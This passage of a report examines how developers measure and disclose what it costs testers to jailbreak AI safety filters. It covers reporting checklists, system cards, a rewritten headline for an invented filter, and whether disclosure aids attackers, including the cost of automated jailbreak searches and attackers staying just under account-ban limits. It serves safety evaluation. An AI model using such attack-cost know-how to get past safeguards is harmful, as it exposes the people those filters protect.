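| Whose costs it counts | Perspective | None |
| Marginal or average costs, and the period | Valuation of costs, time horizon | None |
| Baseline | Comparators | Human or other comparison, safety measures active during the test |
| Attacker's tools, skill and budget | Study population | Threat model, methods of drawing out the model's abilities |
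| Success threshold | Measurement of outcomes | Scoring method, results that would rule a danger in or out |
| Weights and conversions | Valuation of outcomes, currency conversion | None |
| Uncertainty and lower limits | Uncertainty | Uncertainty, number of runs |
| Date and versions | Price date | Exact model version |
| Displacement | None | None |
| Evidence of effect, or a statement that nobody measured it | Outcomes | Conclusions and the evidence for them |

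An evaluator could take the cost items from CHEERS and the testing items from STREAM, and add displacement. The CHEERS item on funding and conflicts of interest is also worth copying because a developer benefits from reporting a high ratio for its own safeguard. The same is true of the STREAM item on what result would have proved the conclusion wrong and whether the evaluators registered this in advance. For example, a developer could announce before a test that it will stop calling the filter effective against novices if testers find a universal jailbreak for less than $5,000.

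More recent guidance on AI evaluation doesn't fill the gap. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out best practice agreed by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they leave out, which would improve any report on attack costs. But its scope excludes tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. The draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, deals with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) comes closer, with a report template that includes the attacker's capabilities and 95% confidence intervals.

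A ratio can be bad even if the report completes a checklist. Husereau and colleagues cite a study of 50 articles that referred to CHEERS, only 42% of which used it appropriately. Some researchers had used it to judge a study's methods or added up its items into a score, which Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage. The invented filter shows why a score would mislead. A report could disclose ten of the 11 items in the table, omitting only whose costs the ratio counts, and readers would still think the ratio was 2.7 instead of 0.4.

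### What developers disclose in system cards

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. McCaslin and colleagues write that these often omit basic details of method. To test its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the new scores unless OpenAI documents the change well.

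*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three system cards from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), no single card met the standard's criteria. The cards came out before the standard, so their developers couldn't have followed it. The comparison is also only indirect evidence about how developers report attack costs, because it covers tests of what models can do.

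McCaslin and colleagues point out that some developers publish only results from models with safeguards switched on, a problem that applies directly to the cost-exchange ratio. If such a model fails to give useful answers about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or a filter may have blocked an answer that a jailbreak would release. A system card is the natural place to publish the missing baseline, the results of the same test with the safeguards off.

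### Rewriting the headline

The developer of the invented filter could replace its headline with this:

> Finding a jailbreak for cyberattack requests cost our testers about $2,000 with the filter on and $400 with it off. The filter costs us and our users about $4,000 a month. We have not measured whether it prevents any cyberattacks.

"Our testers" replaces "attackers" because no attacker has paid anything yet. The dollar amounts give the scale, which "100 times" left out, and show that a criminal gang could easily afford the search. "Us and our users" specifies whose costs the developer counted. The last sentence has to stay with the numbers because a reader who sees only the first two sentences will probably assume that a more expensive attack means fewer attacks.

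The full report can give the ratio along with the other disclosures. For one search a month, the ratio is 0.4, counting running costs only. The $2,000 estimate is based on only 20 jailbreaks, so its 95% interval runs from about $1,300 to $3,300. If we treat the $400 as exact, the ratio is between about 0.2 and 0.7, so even at the high end one attacker pays less than the filter costs.

If the developer does measure an effect, it should report that separately from the ratio. Suppose it switches the filter on for 10,000 randomly chosen accounts and leaves it off for another 10,000. Investigators later trace 15 phishing campaigns to the first group and 40 to the second. The random assignment supports a claim about harm, so the developer could write, "Accounts with the filter produced 15 phishing campaigns, compared with 40 without it. We don't know how many of the missing campaigns moved to other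 services."

### Could full disclosure help attackers?

Most of the items in the table, such as a developer's decision to count each wrong refusal at $5, are of no use to an attacker. The main danger is in disclosing the details of successful attacks, which a report can withhold while still describing the test. Timm and colleagues left operational details out of their public report and used numbers instead of names for the techniques in one chart of how well each worked. They sent the full version to AI companies before publication and offer it to governments, safety institutes and established researchers on request.

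McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for system cards. The developer gives sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, instead of publishing them, and the system card includes a statement from that body. Readers still can't check the details themselves, but they don't have to rely only on the developer's word.

Some useful details are harder to disclose safely. If a report states that the provider bans an account after 20 harmful requests, attackers will stop at 19. Publishing only the added cost might not hide the limit. If accounts sell for $2 each and the report says bans add 10 cents per request, anyone can work out that the limit is 20. The developer could publish a range instead and give the exact figure to the independent body.

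Attackers can also use a published ranking to choose which model to try first. This probably matters little for attackers who already have tools like FAR.AI's. At 9 cents a query, trying 100 random jailbreaks on each of eight requests costs $72 per model, so they could compare four models for about $300. People without such tools learn more from the ranking, but so do the customers and regulators who could press the weaker providers to improve.

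Evaluators haven't settled how much to disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency as the default. AISI considers the question unresolved, because transparency about methods can conflict with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

### Is a single number easier to act on?

A manager with ten minutes to choose a safeguard won't read a table of 11 disclosures. One number is enough for some decisions, such as choosing between two filters that an evaluator tested and costed in the same way. Numbers from separate studies are rarely that comparable. Shahriar and colleagues found that research on attacks against AI agents has no universally comparable measure apart from the attack success rate.

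A single number also gives developers a target. The International Network warns that automated tests can favour what is easy for a machine to score over what evaluators want to know. A provider could raise its jailbreak price by training its filters on the 67 published and in-house techniques that FAR.AI combines, even if attackers using other techniques still got through as easily as before. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars as a warning of how serious this problem can become.

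One compromise is to keep the headline short, but to put beside the ratio any fact whose omission could lead the reader to make the opposite choice. The rest can go in an appendix. For the invented filter, a manager who saw only the ratio of 100 would approve it on cost grounds, but might not after learning about the staff and the wrong refusals. The name of the search software can go in the appendix because the manager doesn't need it to decide.

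Qualifications should appear beside the ratio, because people may otherwise repeat the number without them, as politicians did with the figure of 60,200 lives that Heinzerling criticised. If a headline has room for only one qualification, it should be that nobody has measured the effect on harm.
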